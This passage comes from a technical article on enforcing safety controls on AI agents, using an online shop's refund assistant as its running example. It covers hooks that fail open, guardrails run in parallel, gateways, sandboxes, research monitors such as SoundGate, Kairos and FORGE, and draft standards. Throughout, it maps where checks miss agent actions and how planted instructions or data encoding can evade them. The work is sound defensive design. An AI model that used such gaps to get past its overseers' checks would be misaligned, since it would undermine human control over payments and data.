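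The frameworks differed more in how they handled timeouts. LlamaIndex stopped the tool. The Agents SDK stopped asynchronous tools and raised an error if a developer tried to set a timeout on any other kind, which is inconvenient but makes the limitation clear. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program, and the action took effect after the program had reported the timeout. CrewAI made the caller wait past the deadline until the tool had finished before reporting the timeout.

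A late payment can do further damage because programs often retry after a timeout. The shop should treat the result of a timed-out refund as unknown and ask the payment company whether it went through before retrying.

Khan ranks the approval failure as the most serious of these failures because it defeats the purpose of the control, whereas a late cancellation usually lets through only the one action already under way. In the same paper, Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every effect must pass through.

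### Checks that run beside the action

In the tests above, the framework did more than the person expected while a control was active. A vendor can also design a check to run alongside the agent, usually to save time.

Input guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK work this way by default. According to OpenAI, the SDK starts them alongside the model and tool calls to minimise delay, and the agent may already have run tools by the time a guardrail trips. Suppose the shop's guardrail asks a second model whether a customer's message contains a planted instruction:

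1. At zero seconds, the SDK starts the guardrail and the agent together.
2. At two seconds, the agent's model proposes an 80-dollar refund. This is below the shop's limit, so the refund tool pays it.
3. At three seconds, the guardrail finds a planted instruction and trips.
4. The SDK raises an error and ends the run.

The application's log now shows a blocked request, even though the money is already gone. Anyone who measures the guardrail by how often it triggers would count this as a success.

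In the JavaScript version, setting `runInParallel` to `false` makes the SDK wait for the guardrail before it calls the model. OpenAI's example guardrail against mathematics homework uses this setting. It adds the guardrail's full running time to every request, which is noticeable in a chat. A shop that cares about speed could keep the general check in parallel and attach an input tool guardrail to the refund function, since that kind of guardrail runs before the tool.

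Developers can also make a hook run in the background. In Claude Code, they can do this by setting `async: true` on a command hook. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, the kit for building applications on Claude Code, callbacks can return an asynchronous response. Anthropic says such a response cannot block or change the action, because the agent has already continued, and recommends it only for jobs like logging and notifications.

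Codex has changed how it handles the same setting. In May 2026, OpenAI documented that Codex skipped any hook marked `async: true`. By August, Codex ran these hooks alongside the tool call, according to *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026). Vaughan advises leaving the setting off for any hook that must veto or rewrite a call. After the upgrade, a refund check misconfigured with `async: true` would have started logging decisions without holding back any refunds.

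A hook script can also end up running its check in the background by accident. If a Claude Code hook starts the check as a separate process and then exits, Claude Code stops reading the hook's output shortly afterward. Anthropic warns that a denial printed after that point does not block the call. The script has to print its decision before it starts any background work.

The word "block" in a configuration file doesn't prove that a hook can stop an action. For example, a Codex hook that runs after a tool can return `decision: "block"`, but OpenAI explains that this only replaces the result the model receives and doesn't undo the completed command.

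### Checks that fail and let the action through

A check can crash, run out of time or return something the framework does not understand. The check fails open if the action then goes ahead, and fails closed if the framework refuses the action. Most hooks for coding agents fail open, though the details differ even within one company's products.

| Check before a tool call | After a crash or invalid answer | After a timeout | Setting that blocks the call instead |
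|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code command or HTTP hook (November 2026) | The call continues | The call continues | `onFailure: "block"` |
| Callback in Anthropic's Agent SDK (November 2026) | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call | `onFailure: "block"`, for crashes and invalid answers |
| Codex command hook (April and May 2026) | The call continues | The call continues | None listed |

In both of Anthropic's rows, "continues" means the call goes on to the normal permission rules. A company whose rules deny large refunds or require a person's approval for them still has that protection. If the rules allow the refund tool, nothing else blocks the call.

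A small mistake can stop a command hook from blocking an action. Unix programs conventionally report an error with exit code 1, but Claude Code blocks a call only on exit code 2. If a hook script that checks refunds crashes with code 1, the refund therefore goes through. The same happens if someone has moved the script to another folder. In both cases, Claude Code shows an error notice in the transcript. Anthropic tells developers to watch for this notice the first time a policy hook runs, but on an unattended service there may be nobody to read it.

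Anthropic's command hooks and SDK callbacks handle timeouts differently. Both have ten minutes by default to finish a check before a tool call. If the shop's policy server stalls for that long, a command hook lets the refund continue, whereas an SDK callback blocks it. Moving the check from a script to a callback would therefore protect against a stalled server but not against a crash. Anthropic also counts a callback that returns nothing as a failure, so if a function is missing a `return` on one path, calls that take that path go through.

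The operating system can reverse the default. On a Windows computer without Git Bash, a tool for running Unix-style shell scripts, a failing command hook can block the tool call even if nobody has chosen a setting. According to Anthropic, a PowerShell check that relied on this stops blocking once someone installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds it. Only an explicit setting prevents that change.

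*Codex CLI Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) lists failing open among Codex's design principles. If a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid data, Codex marks the hook as failed and continues the operation. As of May, Codex did the same when a hook that runs before a tool call returned an unsupported field or the unsupported `ask` answer.

This affects scripts written for Claude Code and then moved to Codex. In Claude Code, a refund script can return `continue: false` to stop the agent altogether, but Codex treated that field as unsupported before a tool call and let the refund proceed. Claude Code also accepts the field `suppressOutput` and ignores it. By OpenAI's description, if a Codex script had returned a denial together with that field, the denial would probably not have taken effect. A team that ports a script should test whether it still blocks the actions it should, in addition to testing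 approvals.

In Codex's hook for approval requests, however, three fields reserved for future use failed closed. An unsupported field could therefore stop an action or let it pass, depending on the event.

Developers write the same default into their own checks. In one of OpenAI's examples, an output guardrail asks a second model whether an answer contains mathematics. If that model returns no usable result, the code substitutes `false` and the answer passes. This hardly matters for mathematics, but in a check for leaked addresses, the same line would let an unchecked answer through.

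### Choosing what happens when a check fails

Developers have sensible reasons to let hooks fail open. The *hooks.rs* file in claude_cli_sdk, an unofficial Rust kit for Claude's command-line agent, explains that a misbehaving hook should never block a session permanently. Hooks also do many jobs besides safety, and few developers would want all their work to stop because a script that tidies code after each edit broke.

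Failing closed can also cause problems. Older versions of Claude Code blocked a call after a callback timeout but told the model that the user had rejected it, which made unattended agents stop and wait for instructions. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.210 by telling the model that the hook did not respond in time. Some events should never fail closed. When an agent tries to finish, a blocking hook sends it back to work, and Anthropic exempts these events from `onFailure` because the agent cannot repair a hook that will not run.

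The opposite argument applies to a payment. Under Anthropic's rule for changing models, Claude Code blocks the switch if the hook times out, because "a hook that doesn't answer hasn't approved the switch." Likewise, a hook that times out hasn't approved a refund. Saltzer and Schroeder's case for fail-safe defaults also applies here.

The shop does not need one policy for everything. It could let logging hooks fail open and make the checks on refunds and e-mails fail closed. In Claude Code, that means setting `onFailure` to `"block"` on those hooks, with a few conditions:

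- Command and HTTP hooks need Claude Code 2.1.295 or later. SDK callbacks need version 0.3.317 of the TypeScript kit or 0.2.177 of the Python one.
- The setting has no effect on command hooks that run in the background.
- A callback must let its errors through. If it catches its own error and returns an empty answer, Claude Code treats this as a check with no objection.
- A command hook must exit with code 0 when it approves a call. With the setting on, exit code 1 counts as a failure even if the script printed an approval.

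Codex's May documentation lists no such setting, so the script has to do this. A small outer script could run the real check with a time limit shorter than Codex's own, and exit with code 2 unless the check returns a clear answer. This handles crashes and stalls in the check. If the outer script is missing, this doesn't help, and the shop would need a limit in the payment service.

Anthropic suggests testing the setting by leaving the script out and asking the agent to run a harmless command. The shop could do the same with a one-dollar refund to its own account, once with the script missing and once with a script that sleeps past its time limit. If the setting works, neither refund should arrive.

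## Enforcement placed outside the framework

A company can also put a check at a point that an agent's action must pass through to take effect. For instance, a refund has to reach the payment company, which accepts it only with the shop's key. A check on the connection or on the key works even when the framework calls no hook.

These points lie at different distances from the model. A check close to the model receives a tool name and an amount, while one further away is harder to bypass but may receive only an address and some encrypted bytes.

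### Where a check can go

| Placement | What the check receives | What it can refuse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around a tool's code | The tool's name and arguments | That tool's action | Tools that nobody wrapped, and other requests inside a wrapped tool |
| Gateway for tools | Calls from every agent that connects through it | Calls to the tools behind it | Local tools and hosted tools |
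| Gateway for model calls | The full request and response | A whole request, or a proposed function call | What a tool does once it runs |
| Credential service | Requests that need a credential | Those requests | Actions that need no credential |
| Network proxy | The destination, and the content if it decrypts the traffic | A connection or a request | Local files, and traffic that takes another route |
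| Operating-system sandbox | Access to files, processes and the network | That access | The purpose of a permitted action, and work on remote servers |

A wrapper is code that checks whether a call to a tool is permitted before the tool's function runs. Khan's wrapper is 22 lines of Python and runs no matter which agent calls the tool. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, the tool works normally and nobody notices. Khan also wrote a program that searches source code for direct calls to unwrapped tools, but it misses calls inside third-party libraries and calls chosen at runtime.

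A gateway is a separate program between the agents and their tools, or between the agents and the model provider. One gateway can serve agents built on several frameworks. A gateway for model calls can also refuse any request that turns on a hosted tool or sets its approvals to `never`, which a tool hook cannot do. Once the gateway lets such a request through, the provider runs the tool before the gateway receives the response. Code that contacts the provider directly skips the gateway, so the company also needs a network rule that blocks direct connections to the provider.

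A separate credential service can keep the payment key off the agent's computer, check each refund, and add the key itself. A tool that skips the service then can't pay anyone, and the payment company's error message reveals the mistake. The service doesn't control actions that need no credential, such as sending a customer's order to a public web address. The shop could instead give the agent a restricted key, such as one that allows only small refunds. Khan points out that such a key limits which actions the agent can take but doesn't indicate whether a person has since paused or cancelled the run.

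*Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a limited mode in Codex's optional network proxy that allows only requests meant for reading, such as GET. HTTPS hides the type of request, so the proxy can't tell a GET from a POST unless it decrypts the traffic. Even a GET request can carry data out in its web address, which is how the hijacked agent in David and colleagues' example tries to send out its findings. A read-only rule therefore also needs a list of allowed sites.

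The proxy also depends on whether network access is on, so an administrator has to check both settings. According to OpenAI, turning on the proxy does nothing while network access is off, and commands can connect anywhere if network access is on and the proxy is off.

An operating-system sandbox covers scripts that the agent writes as well as its tools. It normally applies fixed rules, so it can block a payment company's address but cannot hold one refund overnight for an employee to review. Someone can also switch it off. OpenAI documents a Codex mode called `danger-full-access`, which removes the limits on files and the network.

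### Aegis and the path to the model

Aegis, the tool-call firewall introduced at the start, attaches inside the agent's process by replacing functions in the client libraries that contact models, but its policy is on a separate server. When a response contains a proposed tool call, the replacement function sends the call to the server and suspends the agent until the server returns a decision. If a person has to review the call, the agent's process checks for the result every two seconds for up to five minutes.

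Aegis reads the model's response before the framework chooses a handler, so it does not depend on the framework's hooks. Calls to a built-in tool that skips the tool hook should still reach Aegis, as should calls from a subagent in the same process, whether or not the subagent inherits any middleware.

But Aegis depends on how the framework contacts the model. If the framework uses an unsupported library, or starts a subagent in another process without Aegis, the check does not run. Aegis also cannot stop a hosted tool, which has already finished when the response arrives. It does not cover requests made from inside a tool, such as the shop's fraud check inside the refund tool. A compromised tool in the same process might also be able to undo the replacement, since Yuan and colleagues treat their client code as trusted.

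Their evaluation tested how well the server classified calls that reached it. They report that it blocked all 48 attacks and also found harmful text nested 9 and 20 levels deep in a call's arguments. At 50 levels it stopped reading and marked the call as suspicious. All six false alarms among the 500 harmless calls came from ordinary database queries containing "or", which resembled a known attack.

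### SoundGate

SoundGate is Khan's repair for the approval, cancellation and timeout failures described in the previous section. It is a small separate program. Before a tool acts, its wrapper submits three pieces of information: the run, a key that identifies the effect, and whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate releases the effect, refuses it or holds it for a decision, and the wrapper acts only on a release. It has four properties, one for each of Khan's rules about what a stop should do:

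- **Hold until decided.** An effect that needs approval waits until someone decides.
- **Rejection is final.** SoundGate refuses a rejected effect even if the agent submits it again.
- **One release per effect.** If a resumed run repeats an action, SoundGate recognises the key and refuses it.
- **Nothing after a cancellation.** SoundGate refuses late submissions from a cancelled run and drops any effects it was holding for that run.

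The key has to stay the same when a run repeats, because a new random key for each attempt would make a repeated refund look like a new one. The shop could use `refund:K-2041`, which contains the order number. This key would also block a legitimate second refund on the same order, but that mistake produces a visible refusal instead of a double payment.

SoundGate holds only effects that someone has marked for approval. In the earlier example, the confirmation e-mail went out while the refund waited for an employee. SoundGate would hold the refund, but it would release the e-mail at once unless the shop had marked that for approval too. SoundGate also does not read amounts or recipients, so other code has to apply the 100-dollar rule and set the mark.

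#### What Khan verified

Khan verified a mathematical model of SoundGate's decision rules. He used Verus to prove the properties for operations that happen one after another, and TLC to check every order in which operations could interleave in small cases, the largest with about 75 million states. A proof in TLAPS covers any number of runs and keys.

None of these proves that the program matches the model. Khan compared the two on 12 million random operations and found no difference. Khan also used a fourth tool to check small cases of the real program with two threads running at once. The work exposed errors. In one, an agent could resubmit a held effect with the approval requirement turned off. SoundGate would release the effect but keep the old entry, so a later approval would release it again. Khan fixed this error.

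#### Results and delay

In the live tests with unmodified LangGraph, an action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. With SoundGate, this happened in none of another 1,200 runs. SoundGate also stopped the failures in the other five frameworks without changes to their source code.

Khan tested whether SoundGate interferes with ordinary work by running 20 customer service conversations from τ-bench with it and 20 without. SoundGate approved changes automatically in this test, and all 20 changes went through. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change, in conversations that lasted over half a minute. Three tasks succeeded only with SoundGate and five only without it, a difference Khan attributes to variation in the model. Twenty conversations are too few to rule out a small drop in the success rate. When SoundGate saves each decision to disk so that the record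 survives a crash, the median delay under load is about 7 to 11 milliseconds.

#### Making every effect reach SoundGate

All four properties apply only to effects that reach SoundGate, so with wrappers alone, one forgotten wrapper leaves a gap. Khan therefore tested two kinds of Linux kernel rule that let a tool's process connect only to SoundGate. One puts the process in an isolated network, and the other checks each connection with eBPF. Under either rule, an unwrapped tool that tries to contact the payment company gets an error, so a developer finds the gap the first time the tool runs.

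The two rules cover only network traffic. A tool could still write to a shared file or pass data to another local program. In a separate test, an unwrapped tool wrote a file, opened a local connection and created shared memory. All three attempts failed under a further set of kernel restrictions. The rules and restrictions are all Linux mechanisms, and Khan has not built equivalents for other systems.

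The network rules would let the process that runs the shop's function tools connect only to SoundGate. Those tools run in the same process as the framework, which has to contact the model provider, so the shop would have to move them into a separate process. Khan's tests avoided this problem by using scripts in place of live models. The shop would also need another program to send approved refunds to the payment company, since the tools could not connect to it directly. That program could hold the payment key.

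### Kairos

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary around the entire agent by running it in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent can affect the outside world only through a shared working folder, a network proxy that decrypts traffic, and the terminal where the user types. Kairos treats a file change the same way whether it comes from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote.

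#### Postponing a decision

Kairos refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that direct it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It defers everything else to an "oracle", which can be a person or a second model.

The reason for deferring is that one action often isn't enough to reveal an attack. In the researchers' example, an agent follows an outside guide to set up a software project:

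1. The guide tells the agent to add a script that Git will run before every commit. Many real projects do this.
2. The instruction comes from an untrusted source, so Kairos defers the write. It saves the script in a copy of the folder that only the agent can use.
3. The agent continues and makes a commit. The script runs and tries to send a private key to an outside address, which the policy refuses.
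4. The oracle now has evidence that the script is harmful. It refuses the write, and Kairos discards the script.

A web request that changes something can wait at the proxy in a similar way, while the agent receives a stand-in reply. The oracle has to decide on a request for information before it goes through, because the agent needs the real answer. The prototype can keep only one group of deferred effects open, so the oracle has to decide on that group before another effect can wait.

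In the refund case, the assistant might receive a stand-in reply to its refund request and then e-mail the customer that the money is on its way. Kairos would have to hold that e-mail as well. If the oracle then refused the refund, Kairos would notify the assistant but could not remove the false reply from the assistant's context.

#### Its guarantees and their limits

Hempel and colleagues give three guarantees: every effect passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before release, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These hold even if the agent is hostile, as long as the three channels are the only ways out and the host computer and the monitor are sound.

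The guarantees cover where effects stop, but not whether Kairos releases the right effects. Kairos decides whether a value comes from a trusted source by comparing it with trusted text, ignoring spaces and capitalization. An agent could defeat the comparison for sensitive data by encoding a customer's address before sending it.

Kairos also treats the model provider as part of the agent. It decrypts and logs traffic to the provider, then lets it through. Kairos would therefore have no control over a hosted web search or a refund made through hosted MCP, and neither would a hook.

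#### Results

The tests used three benchmarks in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. In AutoDojo, the attacker also rewrites the instructions over six rounds to get past the defense. The figures without the defense for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from those benchmarks' own publications.

| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, Kairos | Tasks completed without an attack, no defense | Tasks completed without an attack, Kairos |
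|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Deferring actions rather than refusing them made the agent much more useful. When Hempel and colleagues had Kairos refuse everything it would otherwise defer, the agent completed only 42.7% of AgentDojo's tasks and was protected about as well. Even with deferral, the agent completed 37.1% of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% undefended, partly because later steps needed the results of deferred actions.

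These figures come from benchmarks that simulate their tools inside one program, so they don't test Kairos at a microVM boundary. The researchers replaced the part that runs the tools with an adapter, which gave Kairos each tool's name and arguments, and they declared in advance which argument was the destination. At the real boundary, Kairos would receive only files and web requests, and its decisions might be worse. The researchers did measure the delay there, which was about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per web request.

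### What the proofs leave open

Several of these systems come with proofs, which can make the coverage question seem settled. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that records every message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced each one. A company writes its policy as logical rules, such as one that blocks an e-mail to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it.

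In a small test, a document contained planted instructions to e-mail secret plans to an attacker. When only a prompt forbade this, the agent sent the plans in all five runs. With FORGE, it never sent them, and it still sent a legitimate e-mail every time. On AgentDojo, adding FORGE to a simpler defense reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

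FORGE guarantees that no action breaks the policy, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives facts that describe events correctly. To meet the first condition, FORGE wraps the code that runs tools in several frameworks, including LangChain and Google's ADK. It also wraps two common Python libraries for web requests, so it would intercept the shop's fraud check if the refund tool used one of them. It would miss a network connection that the tool opened without those libraries.

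The AgentDojo setup also left a gap because FORGE did not check the agent's final reply to the user. Some attacks counted as successful although FORGE had blocked every harmful tool call. After Palumbo and colleagues excluded these, the few remaining successful attacks had worked through that reply.

David and colleagues' proof for alignment contracts has a similar condition, and its structure shows why. The monitor starts with an empty record, which breaks no rule. It then takes the proposed events one at a time. If the contract allows an event, given the record so far, the monitor lets it happen and adds it to the record. Otherwise the record stays the same. The record therefore satisfies the contract at every step:

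$$\mathrm{Run}_C(P) \models C \quad \text{for every finite sequence } P$$

Here $P$ is the sequence of events that reach the monitor, $\mathrm{Run}_C(P)$ is the part it lets through, and $\models C$ means "satisfies the contract $C$". The theorem holds for any $P$, but if the refund tool opens a connection that never reaches the monitor, that connection is not in $P$ and the theorem does not apply to it.

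David and colleagues list the conditions a company has to establish for itself. Every real effect must correspond to a correctly described event. Each event must reach the monitor before it happens, and must not go ahead after a refusal. The event must also declare any flow of data that the contract restricts. The proof assistant Lean checked the theorem but none of these conditions. A hook that runs in the background fails the second condition even if it receives every action.

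Khan reports that SoundGate's own code broke its rules until the verification work exposed the errors. He​re Khan is answering the possible objection that such a proof merely restates its assumption that the gate enforces the rules. The proofs also mean that a company has to trust only a small program, rather than an unpredictable model. That is a real benefit, but the proofs don't show which of the agent's actions reach that program.

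A company also cannot rely on inspecting every tool in advance. David and colleagues show that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever attempt a forbidden effect. For tools that an agent acquires as it works, they recommend a sandbox that forces all effects through the monitor.

### What hooks still contribute

A check at the boundary often lacks the information a policy needs, which Hempel and colleagues call a semantic gap. A rule at the tool level can refer to the recipient of an e-mail or the amount of a refund, whereas a rule at their boundary refers to files, addresses and the values in a request. A proxy that decrypts traffic could extract the refund amount, but someone would have to write code for the payment company's format and update it when the format changes. Hempel and colleagues conclude that tool-level and boundary checks complement each other.

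Hooks can also return a useful explanation when they block a request. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that look up drug labels in a US government database and need a supervisor's approval first. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized requests in 15 runs. When FORGE was added, it blocked 40 requests and let no unauthorized ones through. It returned an explanation, and the agents asked for approval and tried again. All 15 final answers were correct. A kernel rule would have returned an error like "Network is unreachable", which gives the model no indication that asking a supervisor would help.

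David and colleagues keep a tool-level layer in their design for similar reasons, although their theorem does not cover it. This layer can read the content of a request, stop an obviously bad one early and refer an unclear one to a person.

The two kinds of check work best together if the boundary refuses anything that has not passed the tool-level check. A missing hook then causes an error that someone will report. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default to the hook itself. The boundary must also recognise genuine approvals. SoundGate requires each approval to carry a code computed with a secret, so an agent's process without the secret cannot approve its own refund.

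### How OpenAI runs Codex

OpenAI (2026) describes a combination of this kind in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. The company gives its own coding agent several limits:

- A sandbox restricts where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network.
- A network policy allows expected sites, blocks some others and asks for approval for unfamiliar ones.
- Web searches use only OpenAI's cache, which reduces the risk that a search sends data to an outside site.
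- Administrators set these requirements, and employees cannot override them.

When Codex needs to go beyond the sandbox, it asks for approval. A second agent reviews the planned action and recent context, and can approve low-risk requests, as well as riskier ones that the user has authorized clearly enough. Common harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change on GitHub, can run outside the sandbox without approval. Each exempt command gives up some coverage for convenience, so the list of exemptions needs to be designed as carefully as the sandbox.

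OpenAI does not mention hooks in this account. Security software on an employee's computer can report that a process started or a file changed, but not why. That context comes from Codex's own logs, which contain users' prompts, approval decisions and tool results. When the software raises an alert about Codex, another AI agent reads these logs to work out whether the behavior was expected, a harmless mistake or a possible attack, and the security team reviews the agent's conclusion.

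The account shows that a large company finds this arrangement workable, but gives no figures on how many harmful actions the controls stop. The controls are also not fully independent of the framework, because Codex sends the approval requests and writes the logs.

### Outside checks for the refund assistant

The shop could put most of its rules in small services that it controls, each holding one credential. Each service would receive an order number or an amount instead of encrypted traffic, so it could apply the same rules that a hook can.

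| Action | Check outside the framework |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | The database account can read only the current customer's orders |
| 2. Hosted web search | A gateway refuses model requests that turn on hosted search |
| 3. Write a note to memory | The database accepts only fixed fields and a source |
| 4. Start a subagent | None needed if the subagent has no other credentials or network access |
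| 5. Send an e-mail | The mail service looks up the customer's address itself and sends to no other |
| 6. Pay the refund | The payment service requires an employee's approval above 100 dollars |
| 7. Send the order to the fraud service | The network rule blocks the address until the shop lists it |

The third action needs the database check because a background job with no agent hook writes the note. The seventh action would fail in testing, so the shop would find the disclosure before launch.

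With these checks in place, the shop can still use hooks to tell the model that a 140-dollar refund needs approval and to pass the conversation to the employee who has to decide. If the hook crashes, or a new subagent starts without it, the payment service still rejects the refund. An 80-dollar refund for a kettle that was never broken would pass every check in the table, so the shop would still need a hook or an employee to flag the customer's story as suspicious.

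## What an instrumentation standard would have to specify

A check outside the framework can catch actions that no hook reported, but each company has to build that check itself. If framework makers agreed on which events their hooks must cover, one safety layer could work with many frameworks, and an assessor could test every framework against the same list. Linux developers took this approach more than twenty years ago.

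### Hook placement in the Linux kernel

Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a set of authorization hooks inside the Linux kernel. The kernel calls a hook before it performs a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, and a separately written security module can refuse the operation. Organizations can therefore enforce different policies on the same kernel.

The developers of Linux Security Modules placed hooks inside the kernel, but they could have intercepted system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) explain that hooks inside the kernel are faster and more secure, but it is harder to verify that they are in all the right places.

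The same three researchers found that people had put much effort into the design of the hooks and little into checking their placement. In Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, they checked it with CQUAL, a tool that analyses source code without running it. The method resembles the type checking in an ordinary compiler:

1. The analyst chooses the kernel data structures that need protection.
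2. Each value of that kind starts with the label "unchecked". It becomes "checked" when the code passes it to an authorization hook.
3. Functions that perform sensitive operations accept only "checked" values.
4. The tool reports any path on which an unchecked value could reach one of those functions.

The analysis found several potential vulnerabilities in LSM, and the researchers showed that one was exploitable, even though LSM's developers had designed these hooks specifically for security. Kernel updates can also create new gaps. The bibliography site researchr lists a 2016 paper by Talele and colleagues on maintaining hook placements across versions of a program.

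Maintainers of agent frameworks could use a similar method on their own code. The protected value would be a proposed tool call, and every handler that executes a tool would accept only checked calls. The method would probably have found the Codex patch handler that emitted no hook events. It would be harder to apply in Python, which does not check types before a program runs.

However, an agent framework has less control over programs than a kernel does. A Linux program normally has to go through the kernel to open a file, so a complete set of kernel hooks covers every program. But a tool can contact a server without going through the agent framework, so some requests would go unchecked even if every framework hook were in the right place.

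### OpenTelemetry's records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software from different makers a common format for recording what it does. Its basic record, called a span, describes one operation, including when it started and ended. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for operations such as calling a model, creating or invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving data. A later version adds workflows and distinguishes remote agents from those in the same process. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that by August 2026 the list also included memory operations and planning.

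These conventions would help the shop compare records from several frameworks. A refund would appear as a span named `execute_tool` followed by the tool's name, whichever framework ran it. But the conventions define only the record, not a response that a safety layer could send back to refuse the refund. By the time the span is complete, the tool has already returned.

The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry marks them as "Development" and moved them to their own repository in June 2026. Wang found no official release there as of 21 August.

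### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) does define a response. The framework sends each event to a separate program, called a Guardian Agent, which can allow the action, deny it, modify it, ask a person or defer the decision. Pillar Security, which helped found the project, says version 0.1.0 became public on 27 May 2026. In September, OWASP (2026), a community that publishes widely used security guidance, announced that its generative AI project had accepted the standard as a donation.

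Version 0.1.0 defines 16 hooks, but its draft conformance text makes only six mandatory:

- the start of a session
- a user's message, or another event that triggers the agent
- a tool call request
- a tool call result
- the agent's response
- the end of a session

Frameworks "should" implement the hooks for memory writes, subagents and context compaction when they can observe those events. Because "should", unlike "must", permits exceptions in a technical standard, a framework could conform without a hook for the shop's memory note or for the start of its subagent.

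The small core makes the standard easier to adopt. The makers of a simple coding tool can implement it quickly and can add optional profiles for traces, signatures or an inventory of components. But a company that buys a product labelled "ACS conformant" still has to ask which hooks the product implements.

### Comparing declared tools with received events

At the start of an ACS session, the agent's software reports to the Guardian which hooks it implements. The rules for hooks require a tool call request for every action that leaves the agent's reasoning context. But if the Guardian receives no such request during a turn, it cannot determine whether the agent took no such action or its software failed to report one.

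Contributors raised this problem during the review of version 0.1.0. They proposed using the Agent Bill of Materials (AgBOM), an inventory of the agent's models, tools, memory stores and other components:

1. At the start of the session, the Guardian compares the inventory with the declared hooks. If the agent has tools but its software has not declared the tool hook, the Guardian refuses the session.
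2. During the session, the Guardian compares the inventory with the events it receives. If a tool has never produced an event, the Guardian flags it for an auditor.
3. The agent's software can also state which hooks to expect in each turn, so that the Guardian can look for unusual gaps.

The contributors left this out of version 0.1.0 because they had not yet agreed on the minimum set of hooks. They planned the full detection method, including its anomaly thresholds, for version 0.2.

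The comparison would probably catch honest mistakes well. If the shop added a store credit tool and its hook never ran, the tool would appear in the inventory but not in the events. An auditor would then have to find out whether anyone had used it, since an unused tool produces no events either.

The comparison is weaker if someone has compromised the agent's software, because that software supplies both the inventory and the list of hooks and could omit a tool from both. The comparison would also miss the shop's fraud check. The inventory would list the refund tool, and the tool would produce events, but neither would show the request that the tool's code sends to the second model provider.

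### Problems in the first adapters

An adapter translates between a framework's own hooks and a standard. bar-capsule (2026), in *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations*, submitted three of them to the ACS project, for Claude Code, the code editor Cursor and NVIDIA's agent toolkit. All 40 automated tests passed. A reviewer, rocklambros, then ran the code and found several problems:

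- The adapters did not use the standard's message format. The tests passed because the example Guardian made the same mistake, but a Guardian that validated messages would have rejected every one.
- If a Guardian returned an answer that the Claude Code or Cursor adapter did not recognise, the action went ahead.
- The Guardian did not check the start of a subagent in Claude Code, and the documentation did not list this as an exclusion.
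- If a tester had not installed NVIDIA's toolkit, all 12 of that adapter's tests were skipped and the run still ended with "OK".

The reviewer wrote that "green tests on a security control are worse than no tests". In response, bar-capsule added tests against the published format, made the example Guardian restrict the tool that starts subagents, and wrote a suite of 44 conformance tests tied to the text of the standard. To test the suite, bar-capsule introduced four bugs one at a time, and the suite detected all four.

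The standard requires certain fields in each subagent event, and Cursor does not supply all of them. An early version of Cursor's adapter filled the missing fields with generated values, so its messages passed validation without carrying the required information. bar-capsule later removed the subagent-end event, because Cursor could not supply one required value and inventing it would be worse than omitting the event.

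### Interception of MCP messages

A standard can also put the check on the protocol that connects agents to tools. OWASP's *Supported hooks*, part of a closely related specification called AOS, has one hook for messages to an MCP server and another for messages from it. The agent must not send a message that is denied at the outgoing hook or process a reply that is denied at the incoming one.

This would cover every MCP tool, whichever handler the framework uses. It would not cover hosted MCP or tools that do not use MCP.

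The hooks also rely on the agent's software to obey the denial. According to a roadmap in a copy of the ACS repository, the project's third major version is meant to include changes to MCP itself so that the protocol supports denying and modifying operations.

### Other specifications

Microsoft has a separate project with a similar name, the Agent Control Specification, which is in public preview. Microsoft describes its core as a portable manifest, a file that defines where, when and how a system evaluates and enforces policies. The specification's software returns a verdict, but the host program that runs the agent has to enforce it.

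Individuals have also submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. One draft, which the IETF (2026) posted in August, states that no widely adopted standard covers the path from an identity check through policy and execution to the audit record. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) points out that a record of a command such as "stop" or "revoke" does not establish that every enforcement point received or applied it. These drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and they do not represent the IETF's position.

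Risk management guidance is less specific about timing. A profile for AI agents from the University of California, Berkeley, builds on the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises the profile because thresholds trigger its checkpoints, and an agent may already have made the important decisions by the time it crosses a threshold. The commentary instead recommends human approval before a sensitive action. A company could follow guidance that calls for "checkpoints" and still have only hooks that observe.

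| Specification | Version and status | What it defines | Can a receiver refuse an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI | Development; no official release by 21 August 2026 | Records of operations | No |
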